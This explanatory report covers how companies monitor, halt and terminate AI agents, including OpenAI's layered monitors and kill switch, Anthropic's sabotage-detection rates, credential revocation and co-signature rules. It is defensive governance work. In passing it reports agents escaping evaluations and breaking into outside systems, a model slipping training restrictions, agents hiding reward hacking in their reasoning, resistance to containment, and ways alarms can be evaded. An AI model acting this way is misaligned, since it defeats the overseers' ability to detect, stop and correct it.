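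1. Small classifiers examine the model's internal activity. OpenAI sets them to flag as much as possible and accepts the false alarms.
2. An AI reviewer reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use.
3. An investigating agent reconstructs what happened. It can read earlier records and run code in an isolated environment.
4. For sensitive work, a further investigation compares the conversation with network logs and other outside evidence before deciding whether to alert a person.

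The most important training runs and the internal use of OpenAI's programming agent Codex skip the first layer and are checked directly by the AI reviewer. It checks them at the end of each turn and whenever the agent condenses its earlier work, and OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes. High-priority security alerts typically reach staff within 15 minutes of the initial alert. An agent that crosses a boundary just after a check could run for about 30 minutes before the next one, 15 more before staff are alerted and another 30 while they decide, which is long enough for the ledger agent to have finished.

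Even so, people can be fast enough when the harm develops slowly. When OpenAI replayed the July attack through the new monitors, they alerted its security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped. In the actual attack, that alert would have come more than 30 hours before the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. Diario TI's *OpenAI*, an article in Spanish, notes that nobody independent has published a validation of this replay. It also reports that the attack began in evaluations where OpenAI's monitors for such behaviour weren't active, so a faster response rule alone would have made no difference. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that by 18 November the company was monitoring its frontier models in most internal and external settings, including every internal deployment that uses tools.

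### Has OpenAI automated the stop?

OpenAI wants shutdowns in the worst cases to happen without a human decision. Digital Trends' *OpenAI is working on a ‘kill switch’ after an AI escaped* reports that a letter of 2 September, reviewed by Reuters, told members of Congress that OpenAI's engineers were developing systems to shut down AI activity automatically. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* quotes the aim as "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues".

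Later that month, an OpenAI model in training found a gap in the internet restrictions on its training environment and contacted an outside chatbot. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person started to review it three minutes later. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that staff shut the run down by hand about two and a half hours later. OpenAI explained that the run "did not stop automatically as expected", and that this led to confusion about whether it should have been stopped.

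Detection was fast, so nearly all of the delay came after a person had started looking at the alert. If the alert counted as critical, the August rule called for a pause within 30 minutes. Staff may have been slower because they expected an automatic stop. When a run that should stop automatically keeps going, a reviewer can conclude that the system has classified it as safe. A harness that fails to stop a run should therefore raise a second alarm about the failure.

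The technical means of suspension have improved since then. NDTV Profit reports that by late October some critical alerts could automatically pause a workload during the investigation. On 9 November, OpenAI introduced Control Room, a central service that can cut a research job off from its model. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that a monitoring system can send the stop request itself. The longest delay between the request and the end of the model's output is 35 seconds.

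OpenAI has partly met its goal. Its software can now detect a problem and stop a research job without waiting for a person, but the 35 seconds are counted only from the decision to stop the job, whether a person or the software makes it. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI hasn't said how often it has used Control Room or how many false alerts have led to stops. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell whether autonomous shutdown is now routine for severe cases or still an exception.

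If Control Room fails, it denies all requests until it is working again. This protects against an attacker who disables the service, but it also means that an outage affects every job at once, as if each had set off a false alarm. OpenAI can probably accept that for research. A company whose agents answer customers might need a backup service, because a needless stop would do it much more harm.

Anthropic has put more emphasis on finding sabotage than on automatic shutdown, according to Axios. Its report on the risks of Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026, describes monitoring that can flag suspicious behaviour, hold up risky actions and alert people. Anthropic ran the monitor ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. It caught 8 attacks every time, 12 between one and nine times, and 20 never, so the overall detection rate for a single run was between 23% and 47%. METR, a research organisation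 that tests AI systems, also spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system and found several vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. With detection rates this low, catching more of the attacks matters more than deciding how to respond to alarms.

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) is a proposal by Google DeepMind researchers, not an account of the company's own procedure. For future markets in which many AI agents trade with one another, it recommends that people verify agents' outputs, such as payments, code and messages to outsiders, before these affect real systems. This is the strictest version of calling a person first, because the action waits even when there is no alarm. It would be unworkable for an advertising agent that places hundreds of bids a day, but the retailer could use it for contracts and large campaigns.

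### Staff who learn to dismiss alarms

The break-even calculation supports tolerating many false alarms, on the assumption that whoever checks an alarm gives it proper attention. But a manager who has found eleven alarms in a row to be false will expect the twelfth to be false too. Knight's staff generally didn't read the 97 e-mails about the faulty router, and the testers in Anthropic's comparison caught fewer dangerous commands the longer they worked. Suspending the agent before anyone checks the alarm doesn't solve this, because a manager can restart an agent as carelessly as she can dismiss an alert.

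The result can change if staff stop checking alarms carefully. Suppose the retailer can also use the detector on a stricter setting, which catches 7 of the 10 violations and raises only 14 false alarms. If staff check every alarm properly, the sensitive setting saves $68,200 after the cost of needless stops, and the strict one saves $65,800. But if the sensitive setting's 100 false alarms lead staff to dismiss a third of the real ones, it prevents only 6 violations and saves $38,800. The strict setting is then much better, provided that fewer false alarms keep the staff attentive.

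A second automatic check can make this choice unnecessary. If it passes on 8 of the 9 real alarms and only 5 of the 100 false ones, staff receive 13 alarms, most of them real. Suspending the agent only on these would save $77,400 before the cost of the second check, more than either setting saves alone. OpenAI's layers work this way. A sensitive detector that takes little compute runs first, then slower investigators remove false alarms before anyone receives a page.

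However, the second check helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Tomašev and colleagues set the same condition for their layered defences, which are robust if the layers' failures are largely uncorrelated. Two reviewers that both read a model's stated reasoning may both accept the same false explanation. OpenAI's comparison with network logs is valuable because the logs show a connection to a forbidden server regardless of what the model wrote about it.

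A filter can also miss violations that nobody then looks for. OpenAI sends a random 5% of the activity that its first detectors don't flag to the next layer. This sampling will reveal a detector that misses a common problem, but it is much less effective for rare ones. The example detector missed one violation in 10,000 runs, and a 5% sample would have only a 5% chance of including it.

The retailer can measure its staff's attention by planting test alarms among the real ones. If the manager approves an obviously forbidden audience within ten seconds, she probably has too many alarms to handle, and a stricter setting or a second check would help more than a reminder to be careful.

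### Responses short of suspension

The harness can respond to a weak alarm with something cheaper than a suspension. It can warn the manager, throttle the agent, or restrict it by taking away some of its tools. Each step up costs more if the alarm is false and prevents more harm if it is real. The break-even formula can choose between two neighbouring steps if *C* and *H* stand for the extra cost and the extra harm prevented. With invented figures for the advertising agent, the thresholds are:

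| Response | Cost if the alarm is false | Harm prevented if it is real | Best response above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warn the manager | $2 | $500 | 0.4% |
| Throttle the agent | $30 | $3,000 | 1.1% |
| Restrict its tools | $80 | $6,000 | 1.6% |
| Suspend the agent | $200 | $9,800 | 3.1% |

Suspension now needs a probability of 3.1% instead of 2%, because the alternative is to restrict the agent, which prevents $6,000 of harm for $80. Suspension therefore has to prevent enough further harm to justify its additional cost of $120, and at a probability of 8% it still does.

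Tomašev and colleagues propose tiered circuit breakers for their markets of agents. These breakers apply stronger measures as a measured risk passes successive limits. Responses can also vary in scope. Axios describes a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft that lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or, in an emergency, an entire company account. If one of the retailer's agents misbehaves, the manager will usually want to stop only that agent, but she may need to stop several if they use the same stolen key.

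A steady trend can justify a warning before the agent reaches any limit. *Governing What You Cannot Observe* (Marín and Chaudhary, 2026) describes software that extrapolates from an agent's recent behaviour to estimate when it will cross a limit. If the advertising agent's drift grows by five percentage points a week and the limit is 30%, the software could warn the manager after two weeks that she has about four weeks left. The estimate assumes that the trend stays roughly straight, so it won't help with an agent whose behaviour changes suddenly.

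### Limits that software can only tighten

Marín and Chaudhary also propose that the software may tighten an agent's limits or stop it, but never relax them. Their software passes each action through a series of checks, and a later check can't overrule an earlier refusal. If *u* is the present limit, the software's permitted choices are:

{any new limit *u′* ≤ *u*} or STOP

Once the harness has tightened a limit, only a human operator can relax it. For example, if the harness cuts the advertising agent's daily limit from $2,000 to $500 because of a suspicious pattern, only the marketing manager can raise it again.

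The rule exists because anyone who can cause the software to relax a limit can get around that limit. An attacker who controlled the agent could otherwise make it behave well for a week, wait for the ceiling to return to $2,000 and then spend the money. An attacker who can only cause the software to tighten limits can disrupt the retailer's advertising, which is less harmful than stealing its money or data.

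But false alarms accumulate under this rule. If each one halves the ceiling, four reduce it from $2,000 to $125, and the agent can hardly work. Marín and Chaudhary describe a similar spiral, in which stricter thresholds cause more blocks, and the blocks count as further anomalies, which justify the strict thresholds. A tightened limit therefore needs a date by which a person must review it. It should not expire automatically on that date, because an attacker could then wait for the limit to lift.

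Marín and Chaudhary prove that the software always has a permitted choice, because STOP is always on the list. The proof doesn't show that an agent under tightened limits can still do useful work, and they leave that question, along with all quantitative testing, to later research. They say they would rather accept some false alarms than miss violations, but they seem to contradict this by assigning a penalty of 2 to a false alarm and only 1 to a miss. If these penalties directly measure the harm from each error, the break-even formula means the software would act only when the probability of a violation reached about 67%. Anyone who adopts the design should base the penalties on the harm each error would cause in their own setting.

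### A rush to act before the halt

An automatic halt can change the behaviour it is supposed to limit. This appeared to happen in January 2016, when China's stock exchanges introduced a market-wide circuit breaker. Trading stopped for 15 minutes if the CSI 300, an index of 300 large companies, moved by 5%, and for the rest of the day if it moved by 7%.

On 4 January, the first trading day of the year, the index fell by 5% in the early afternoon, and within ten minutes after trading restarted its loss had reached 7%. On 7 January the index passed both limits less than half an hour after the market opened, and the 15-minute halt took up much of that time. The regulator withdrew the breaker that evening, after four trading days.

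The usual explanation is a "magnet effect". Traders who expect a halt sell early so that they aren't stuck with shares they can't sell, and their selling pushes the index towards the limit. China's securities regulator acknowledged such an effect when it withdrew the breaker, although it denied that the breaker was the main cause of the fall. Chen, Petukhov, Wang and Xing's *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024) shows in a mathematical model that a breaker can make prices more volatile as they approach the limit, which makes a halt more likely.

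The Chinese episode is weak evidence for this explanation, because investors had other reasons to sell. The currency was falling, manufacturing figures were poor, and a ban on share sales by large shareholders was about to expire. The index also lost about a fifth of its value over January, although the market had no breaker for most of that month. In the United States, by contrast, a breaker halted trading on four days in March 2020, and a working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm.

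The designs were different too. The American limits are at 7%, 13% and 20%, so after the first halt the market can fall another six percentage points before the second. The Chinese market had only two limits. When trading resumed after the first halt, everyone knew that another small fall would close the market for the day, which gave them a good reason to sell immediately. This is a plausible explanation for the different outcomes, though two days of Chinese trading are too few to prove it.

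An AI agent could rush in the same way only if it knew about the limit and could gain by acting before reaching it. Suppose the harness tells the advertising agent that it will lose access to new campaigns when its drift reaches 30%. An agent told to maximise sales might then launch every campaign it has planned while it still can. Whether current agents would do this is an open question, but the retailer can easily make a rush pointless. A cap on the rate of spending still applies just below the limit, and reserving the money for each bid prevents a burst of parallel bids from passing the ceiling. To plan its work, the agent needs to know its remaining budget but not the exact drift threshold.

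An agent may also learn to avoid triggering the alarm while still committing the violation. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI has observed agents that kept exploiting flaws in their rewards but hid this in their reasoning. If training lowers a model's reward whenever a monitor catches misconduct, the model can improve its score by concealing the misconduct. OpenAI therefore leaves the reward unchanged when a monitor flags a training sample, and keeps the sample in training.

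The retailer doesn't train its model, but it could create the same problem by trying several versions of its agent and keeping the one that raises the fewest alarms. That version may be the best behaved, or the detector may be worst at recognising its violations. Before choosing it, somebody should review a random sample of its work, including runs that raised no alarm.

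## Carrying out a suspension: what has to be switched off

When the harness or a manager suspends an agent, ending the process that runs its model prevents new decisions, but earlier ones can still take effect. If the advertising agent has scheduled a bid increase for 6 p.m., the scheduler will carry it out whether or not the agent is running.

### What continues after the process ends

An agent may have passed work to other agents, given them credentials, put messages in a queue, set timers or reserved something with an outside company. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, point out that any of these can outlast the agent's process and still have an effect under the agent's old permission.

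The usual signs that an agent has stopped are therefore incomplete. A job on somebody else's server may still be running after the process on the retailer's computer ends. A service that confirms a cancellation may only have accepted the request. Revoking a token, a temporary digital pass, prevents its further use, but a service that has already accepted an order may carry it out without checking the token again.

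In a small test without real outside services, Zhu and Wang found that a scheduled action still took effect in two runs where they only cancelled the task, and in one where they only withdrew the permission centrally. The action failed in two runs where the receiving system also refused the old permission.

Common agent frameworks have the same weakness. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested six of them, including LangGraph and OpenAI's Agents SDK. In all six, an action could take effect after the framework had reported the run as cancelled. Whether it did depended on details an operator would hardly notice, such as whether a tool ran on a separate thread. The tests used tiny programs without a language model, so they show that the fault exists but not how often it causes trouble.

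### The order of the steps

The law gives owners little help with the sequence. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, surveyed 40 AI governance instruments and found that only seven contain binding requirements for stopping a system. None gives a complete account of how to coordinate the stop, what to preserve or when to resume. A sensible order for an AI agent is:

1. Refuse new tool calls. This takes one change in the harness, and it keeps the list of unfinished actions from growing.
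2. Freeze the agent's credentials, because anything that holds them could otherwise act without going through the harness.
3. Stop sub-agents and scheduled work, which may have credentials of their own.
4. Settle or reverse unfinished actions. Until the earlier steps are complete, new ones can appear while staff work through the list.
5. Preserve the agent's memory and logs, which the later audit will need.
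6. Prevent an automatic restart, since many systems restart a failed process by themselves.
7. Tell the people affected, so that nobody relies on the agent or switches it back on by mistake.

Software can carry out the first three steps within seconds, while the fourth often needs a person. The harness can leave the model's process paused until it has saved the memory, because a process that can't call tools does no harm. An agent that can run code with its own internet connection is an exception, and the harness has to cut that connection in the first step. No step should depend on the agent's cooperation, because agents have resisted containment both in controlled tests and in a real incident in 2026, as Perez documents.

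### Refusing calls and freezing credentials

The refusal works immediately only if the harness checks, before every action, whether the agent is suspended. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) describes a system that does this, so a stop takes effect at the agent's next action instead of when its credential expires. The check must be fast because every request has to wait for it.

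Khan built a similar gate outside the frameworks, which added about a millisecond to each action that changed data. The framework was supposed to pause for a person's approval in 1,200 runs with live models, but in 215 of them another action from the same step went ahead during the pause. This never happened with the gate. Khan chose the tasks to provoke the fault, and on an independent benchmark the models mostly made changes to data one at a time. The gate works only if every action passes through it.

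Credentials are harder to switch off because they are spread over several systems. The identity company Okta tells administrators to manually disable the agent's record, the application linked to it and the server that authorises it. This stops the agent from obtaining new tokens. The owner also has to revoke the tokens the agent already holds, since a one-hour token issued at 2:05 p.m. could otherwise work until 3:05. NHIMG, a trade publisher, says the owner must also revoke refresh rights, which let an agent exchange an old token for a new one.

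Advice differs on how soon to revoke the agent's own credential. NHIMG recommends revoking it immediately after ending the session. ATXP's *How to Revoke an AI Agent's Access Without Breaking Everything* recommends first reducing the agent's spending limit to zero or removing its permissions, then looking for delegated credentials and open transactions, and only then revoking the credential. ATXP's order makes sense if the retailer needs the credential to cancel the agent's bids, but a zero spending limit would not stop the agent from sending e-mails or copying customer data.

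The retailer can avoid this choice by giving the harness its own key to the advertising platform. The harness can then freeze the agent's key at once and still cancel the bids. Freezing the key suits a suspension because the manager can unfreeze it later.

### Sub-agents and scheduled jobs

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes that revoking one credential should invalidate every credential derived from it, including those of sub-agents. Each outside company would still have to receive notice of the revocation before it could refuse a copy of the credential. ATXP warns that revoking an agent's own credentials doesn't automatically revoke those it has passed on, so an owner should assume that each one needs separate attention unless tests show otherwise.

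To find the sub-agents, the harness needs a record of which agent started which. Kelly argues in *AI Agent Kill Switches* that the software running the agents must keep this record, because nobody can rely on a model to keep track of every sub-agent it has started. The record should also include timers and scheduled jobs, such as the 6 p.m. bid increase.

Some helpers work for more than one agent. Suppose an advertising agent is suspended while it and a customer service agent are both using the same translation agent. Stopping the translator would interrupt customer service, but letting it run could allow it to complete a forbidden task for the advertising agent. Zhu and Wang propose cancelling only the work that depends on the suspended agent's permission. The translator may continue a shared task if the customer service agent's permission is enough on its own, and the system must record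 that change.

### Settling unfinished actions

The harness may still be able to cancel an action that has started. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *When Does Authorization End?*, uses the term "effect frontier" for the last point at which somebody can prevent an action's effect. After that point, the harness can only respond to the result.

Withdrawing an agent's permission may not stop a request that has already passed the permission check. Santos-Grueiro tested this with Kafka, software that passes messages between programs. After every server had withdrawn a program's permission to write, a request that had passed the check earlier still completed its write. Santos-Grueiro's remedy was a gate that blocks new requests and waits for earlier ones to finish before reporting that the revocation is complete. In a test system, the gate prevented writes of the type studied from happening after that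 report. An owner should therefore expect some actions to finish after the suspension begins, and shouldn't record the agent as stopped until they have.

If it is too late to cancel, the owner may be able to take a compensating action, a new action that offsets the first, such as refunding a payment or correcting a mistaken e-mail. But the customer has still read the e-mail, and if the agent has sent customer data to a stranger, a request to delete it can't guarantee that no copies remain. Santos-Grueiro also insists that later compensation doesn't erase a violation, so the log must keep both the original action and the correction.

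A few actions should be allowed to finish because stopping halfway would do more harm. Perez notes that an abrupt stop in a chemical plant can cause the release it was meant to prevent, so operators shut the plant down in a set order. The EU's AI Act similarly requires that a high-risk system can halt "in a safe state", although Perez criticises it for not defining the term. Letting an AI agent finish an action is reasonable if the remaining steps are already fixed and need no new decision from the model.

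The harness needs a time limit for finishing pending work. Workato's *Stop an on-prem agent* gives an example from ordinary connector software, which the company also calls an agent. It advises customers to stop sending the software new work before shutting it down. By default, the software then has 30 seconds to finish its pending requests.

Sometimes nobody knows whether an action has gone through, and Zhou and Zhang (2026) warn in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* that a retry can then repeat it. The harness should check with the receiving service before retrying. It can also give each action a unique number, so that services that support this can detect and ignore repeats.

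### Suspending the advertising agent

Suppose the advertising agent makes its third different attempt to use health data at 2:10 p.m., and the harness suspends it. The agent has spent $1,180 that day, and the harness is holding $270 for nine bids of up to $30 each. The harness refuses new calls, freezes the agent's key, pauses a helper that is drafting advertisements and disables the 6 p.m. bid increase. That leaves five pieces of unfinished work:

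| Unfinished work | Treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Eight live bids | Cancel them | The manager can easily place them again |
| One bid to which the platform has not replied | Ask the platform and keep the $30 in reserve | The bid may have gone through |
| A transfer of $300 between two campaigns, with the new budget raised but the old one not yet cut | Restore the new campaign's previous budget | Both campaigns could otherwise spend the same $300 |
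| The removal of 400 customers who withdrew their consent, with 250 already removed | Let the harness finish | The other 150 would keep receiving targeted advertisements |
| A $640 invoice that the agent has approved but the manager has not | Hold it for a person to check | The retailer may owe the money, but the agent's approval is no longer reliable |

Six of the eight cancellations succeed. The other two bids have already won at $25 each, so the retailer owes $50. The platform later replies that it never received the ninth bid. The harness records $50 as spent and releases the other $220, which brings the day's total to $1,230.

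Zhu and Wang's system gives one of three results: the old permission can no longer cause an effect, it still can, or there is not enough evidence to tell. The ninth bid belongs in the third category until the platform replies.

The invoice is for search advertisements that ran the previous week. The agent checked the invoice against the number of clicks and approved it, and the payment system is now holding the payment until the marketing manager approves it too. If nobody tells her about the suspension, she may approve the payment at 4 p.m., relying on the agent's check. The harness should withdraw the agent's approval and ask somebody to check the invoice again before it is due.

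When a customer uses AgentValet's *Suspend all agents* feature, every queued approval expires unanswered. That is a safe default for a new purchase, but simply cancelling the approval request for this invoice could leave it unpaid, because no person has taken over responsibility for it.

### Saving the agent's work and keeping it stopped

The harness should save the agent's instructions, conversation, working files and list of pending actions before it ends the process. It should also pause any automatic deletion of logs. The saved state lets the agent resume its work later, but a restarted agent can repeat actions it completed before the suspension.

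Khan found this fault in LangGraph and its JavaScript version. Both restarted the paused step from the beginning, so any action taken earlier in that step ran twice. Three other frameworks avoided this by keeping a record of completed work. If the advertising agent had placed a $100 bid just before such a pause, it could place the same bid again on resuming. The retailer should compare the saved list with the platform's records before resuming the agent.

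The agent may also restart without anyone choosing to resume it. A new customer record, an incoming e-mail or a timer can trigger a run, so the harness has to disable these triggers as well as stop the process. ServiceNow's product feature *Kill Switch in Now Assist AI Agents* addresses a related problem, in which a trigger keeps starting an agent on the same records. It monitors triggers and can disable one that passes a threshold. For a suspended agent, the harness should keep every trigger disabled until a person approves the restart.

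The marketing manager needs to know which campaigns have stopped and what work she must take over. Suppliers who deal with the agent by e-mail also need to know about the suspension, because of the agent's apparent authority. The harness should also hold back automatic messages announcing that a task is complete, a precaution Kelly takes from the software company Arize. Otherwise, the sales team might receive a message that a new campaign is live when the agent has only half built it.

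### How much to stop

A stop can cover a single request or every agent a company runs. For the retailer, the main choices are:

| Scope | What stops | When the retailer might use it |
|---|---|---|
| Request | One action | The agent bids $600 on one search term |
| Session | One run of the agent and the helpers it started | A market analysis is stuck in a loop |
| Agent | Every session under that agent's identity | The agent keeps trying to use health data |
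| Organisation | All the company's agents | An attacker can issue credentials for any of them |

In this report, stopping a request is a block. Stopping a session is often enough to end a loop, but after a policy violation, other sessions with the same instructions could repeat it. Stopping the whole organisation prevents the most harm in an emergency but also interrupts the most legitimate work.

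The advertised scope of MuleSoft's Agent Kill Switch is broader than what its instructions cover. Axios lists all four scopes and reports that the product blocks any credentials the agent needs. MuleSoft's *Detect and Contain Rogue Agents* describes a control that blocks one agent's identity at a model proxy, the gateway through which the agent reaches its model. Customers must apply the control to every proxy they want to protect, and it works only on gateways they manage themselves.

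In MuleSoft's documented procedure, software flags suspicious behaviour, but a person has to review the case and choose to quarantine the agent, so the suspension is not automatic. MuleSoft claims that quarantine is instant, that an administrator can undo it in seconds, and that the platform logs every action. It also told Axios that "the kill order holds, even if the agent tries to evade it". The documentation gives no measurements to support these claims.

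Blocking access to the model prevents new decisions and stops the agent's spending on tokens, but it does not by itself cancel the nine bids or the 6 p.m. job. MintMCP's *Operational controls* describes a switch that rejects every tool call an organisation sends through MintMCP's gateway. Existing sessions fail on their next request, with no grace period. The retailer would want both controls, plus a way to cancel what the agent has already sent.

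An owner can stop one part of a system only if it can tell that part from the rest. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. As Perez recounts, Anthropic could not separate its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The retailer would have the same problem if all its agents used one identity, because the manager could not suspend the advertising agent without stopping the others.

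### Testing the stop before an emergency

The most useful measure of a stop is the time from the trigger to the agent's last effect, which can be much longer than the time it takes to end a process. The 35 seconds that OpenAI reports for its Control Room, for example, run until the model stops producing output, so they don't account for an order the model has already sent. The retailer should also record how many actions took effect after the trigger and what they cost.

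Suppose the retailer runs a drill in a test account with $1 bids. The trigger fires at 10:00:00, and the process ends five seconds later. A bid sent at 10:00:01 wins at 10:00:20. At 11:00, a forgotten scheduled job places four more bids. The time to the last effect is therefore an hour, and five actions occurred after the trigger. If the staff had stopped watching after ten minutes, they would have recorded a stop time of 20 seconds.

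A drill should last longer than the agent's longest-lived token and the longest gap between its scheduled jobs. For a weekly job, staff can schedule the next run earlier instead of waiting a week. They should start some drills while a bid is in progress or a helper is running, because a stop that works on an idle agent may fail on a busy one. TechTarget also recommends controlled shutdowns in live operation to measure the response time and verify that the credentials no longer work. It recommends that an agent switch to a locked or limited mode if the control system loses its connection, which staff can test by disconnecting the control system.

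One successful drill is weak evidence that a stop works, because a stop that fails 14% of the time still has about a 5% chance of passing 20 independent drills in a row. Staff should therefore look at the slowest result as well as the average, and investigate every late action, even if it cost only a dollar.

Test results can also go out of date. Kelly observes that normal operation rarely exercises a kill switch, so a login system change or framework update can break it without anybody noticing. Kelly's employer sells such controls, but the risk is a good reason to repeat the drill after a change of model, framework or credentials, as well as on a regular schedule.

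The retailer can make part of the suspension process a routine operation by giving the agent credentials that expire after five minutes. The harness renews them while the agent is in good standing, and suspends the agent partly by refusing the next renewal. A fault in the renewal system shows up quickly because an agent in good standing loses its access. If immediate revocation fails in an emergency, the agent's own credentials last at most another five minutes, although orders it has already sent can still complete after that.

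## Who may suspend an agent and who must co-sign its termination

A suspension gives the owner time to decide whether to reinstate or terminate the agent, and either decision needs more care than the suspension did. A sensible rule lets software or any one responsible person suspend an agent, but requires a second, independent approval (a co-signature) before a termination takes effect.

### Why termination needs a second signature

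The argument for treating the two decisions differently has five premises:

1. The owner can undo a suspension, so a needless one might cost the retailer only $200.
2. Waiting to suspend can be expensive, as the ledger agent's $50,000 bill shows.
3. The owner can't fully undo a termination. The retailer could build another agent from the same instructions, but it would need new credentials and a new approval, and any memory that staff had deleted would be gone.
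4. A suspended agent does no further harm, so its termination can wait.
5. A second person will catch some bad decisions.

Requiring a second signature before a suspension would therefore risk a large loss to prevent a small one. A second signature takes little effort before a termination, though, and can prevent a lasting mistake. If a wrongful termination costs the retailer $5,000 in rebuilding work, one in ten proposals to terminate is wrong, and the second signer catches half of the wrong ones, the co-signature saves an average of $250 per proposal and takes perhaps an hour of somebody's time.

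OpenAI's 30-minute rule for critical alerts reflects the same preference for stopping first. *Distributed Kill Switch*, a wiki page based on a talk by the research firm Gartner, goes further and proposes letting everyone who works with an agent halt it without explaining why at the time. Fewer people could order broader halts, so any team member could stop one task, but only a council could stop all of a company's agents. The page's only named example is Luyan Industries, a Chinese maker of automotive electronics that reportedly lets any employee stop a project, but nobody has independently confirmed the claimed benefits. The page also recommends that companies review each halt without punishing the person who ordered it. This is good advice because employees who expect to be blamed for a false alarm will hesitate to stop an agent.

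### When a suspension does lasting harm or fails

Suspending an agent that supports a vital service may cause irreversible harm, even if the agent can be restarted. For example, if a hospital pharmacy uses an agent to reorder medicines, a mistaken suspension could cause a patient to miss a dose, and restarting the agent wouldn't undo the harm to that patient.

The better way to limit the harm of a needless stop is to prepare a fallback, such as a pharmacist ready to place the orders by hand. Requiring two signatures for suspension would let a real violation continue while staff looked for the second signer. Suppose a justified stop prevents $9,800 of harm and, without a fallback, a needless stop costs $40,000. Under the break-even formula used earlier, suspension is then worthwhile only if the probability of a violation is above 80%. If a fallback reduces the cost of a needless stop to $800,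 that threshold falls to about 7.5%. Where no fallback exists, the harness could take away the agent's riskiest tools and leave the rest running.

Some violations continue even after a suspension. Suppose a thief has copied the advertising agent's key and is running a second copy of the agent on an outside server, where the retailer's harness can't pause it. The only urgent step is to revoke the key permanently. One person should be able to do this without a co-signature, because a replacement key is easy to issue. Retiring the agent's identity and its right to run can still wait for a second signature, because those steps would do nothing more to stop the copy.

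In rare cases, stopping an agent may require permanently destroying something, such as a server that holds the only copy of its memory. One person should be able to do this in an emergency, and a second should review the decision within a day. The review discourages people from calling an ordinary case an emergency. The owner should list the permitted emergency steps in advance, since people make mistakes under pressure, as Knight's engineers did.

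### Signers who caused the fault or want the evidence gone

Suppose the marketing manager told the agent to find customers with expensive health needs, and the agent tried to build an audience of people with diabetes. She may want to terminate it quickly so that people blame the agent and don't examine her instruction. She should still be able to suspend it, because a suspension made for bad reasons does little damage. But a deputy should co-sign its termination or reinstatement in her place.

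The harness can enforce part of this by excluding anyone who changed the agent's instructions, limits or data labels in the 30 days before the violation. It can't detect an instruction that a manager passed on in conversation, so each signer should also have to declare any involvement.

A second signature offers little protection if both signers would benefit from losing the evidence. If the agent has used health data illegally, the marketing manager and the engineer who built it may both want its log to disappear before a regulator asks for it. The retailer can remove this motive for termination by withdrawing the agent's right to run without erasing its records, which should stay in storage that neither signer can alter. IMDA similarly recommends that organisations prevent anyone from deleting the records of an agent's failures.

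### Choosing the two signers

Each candidate knows something useful about the case, but also has an interest that could affect the decision:

| Candidate | What they know | Interest that could bias them |
|---|---|---|
| Business owner | What the agent was supposed to do and what its absence costs | Loses sales while the agent is idle, and may have given the faulty instruction |
| Technical owner | How the agent works and whether a fault is repairable | May have caused the fault, or may want to save their own work |
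| Security | Whether an attacker was involved and which credentials still work | Takes the blame for the next breach but gains nothing from the agent's sales |
| Risk or compliance | The policies, past violations and duties to regulators | Has the same reason for caution, and may have approved the agent at launch |
| Legal | Contracts, liability and which records the company must keep | Has a duty to protect the company, which may favour saying little |
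| Outside party, such as an auditor | How similar failures arose elsewhere | Depends on the company for fees, and may be slow to respond |

No candidate is both well informed and free of bias, so the two signers should have different interests. For the retailer, the marketing manager could propose termination and the compliance officer could co-sign it. The manager will tend to underestimate the risk of keeping the agent, and the officer will tend to overestimate it. If the agent was attacked, the head of security would be a better second signer. An outside party is worth the delay when the violation involves senior managers, because everyone else listed in the table may work for them.

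These roles can easily overlap, as one set of published templates shows. The FSI Agent Governance Framework, available on GitHub, is meant for financial firms that use Microsoft's tools and was not issued by a regulator. Its *RACI Matrix*, a chart of who does what, requires the compliance officer, among others, to approve a high-risk agent before launch. After an incident, the same officer has 24 hours to investigate the root cause, which may be something the officer missed when approving the agent. Internal audit only observes the committee that approves these agents, so it is better placed to review them afterwards.

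The *RACI Matrix* also allows small firms to give several roles to one person, but warns them to keep enough separation of duties for critical controls. A termination rule should therefore require signatures from two different people, because someone who is both compliance officer and head of AI governance could otherwise sign for both roles.

### Why an agent can't be a signer

Letting an agent provide one of the signatures could save a company time, but the suspended agent is clearly unsuitable, because its answer would come from the same model, instructions and data that produced the violation. Mythos 5's invalid justifications in AISI's tests show why a persuasive explanation from an agent is weak evidence that it should keep running.

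A second agent under the same owner isn't an independent co-signer either. Anyone who can edit its instructions, replace its model or use its key can determine whether it signs. If the marketing manager has that access, she can sign once under her own name and again through the agent.

Two agents may also make the same mistakes. Two independent signers who would each approve 20% of wrongful terminations would both approve only 4% of them, but two copies of the same model that always make the same errors would both approve 20%. Using an agent run by another company would reduce both problems, but that agent couldn't be held accountable for its decision. IMDA says that the organisations that deploy agents and the people who oversee them remain accountable for what the agents do, so a person at the other company should sign instead.

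Agents can still help the signers decide, for example by summarising the log or pointing out an action they missed. The rules could also allow an agent to suspend another agent, since a person can reverse a mistaken suspension.

### Where the two-person principle comes from

Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder described the principle of "separation of privilege" for computer security in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). They argued that a lock that needs two keys is more robust than a lock that needs one, because if different people or organisations hold the keys, no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open it. Their examples were bank safe-deposit boxes and nuclear weapons that fire only if two people give the correct command.

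In both examples, the dangerous event is the lock opening, so it does no harm if a key holder is absent and the lock stays shut. Termination works the same way, since a missing signature leaves the agent suspended. If suspension also required two signatures, a missing one would leave a malfunctioning agent running.

The EU's AI Act uses the principle for one kind of decision. Article 14(5) covers systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. The requirement doesn't apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is deemed disproportionate under EU or national law. The article doesn't cover terminating AI agents.

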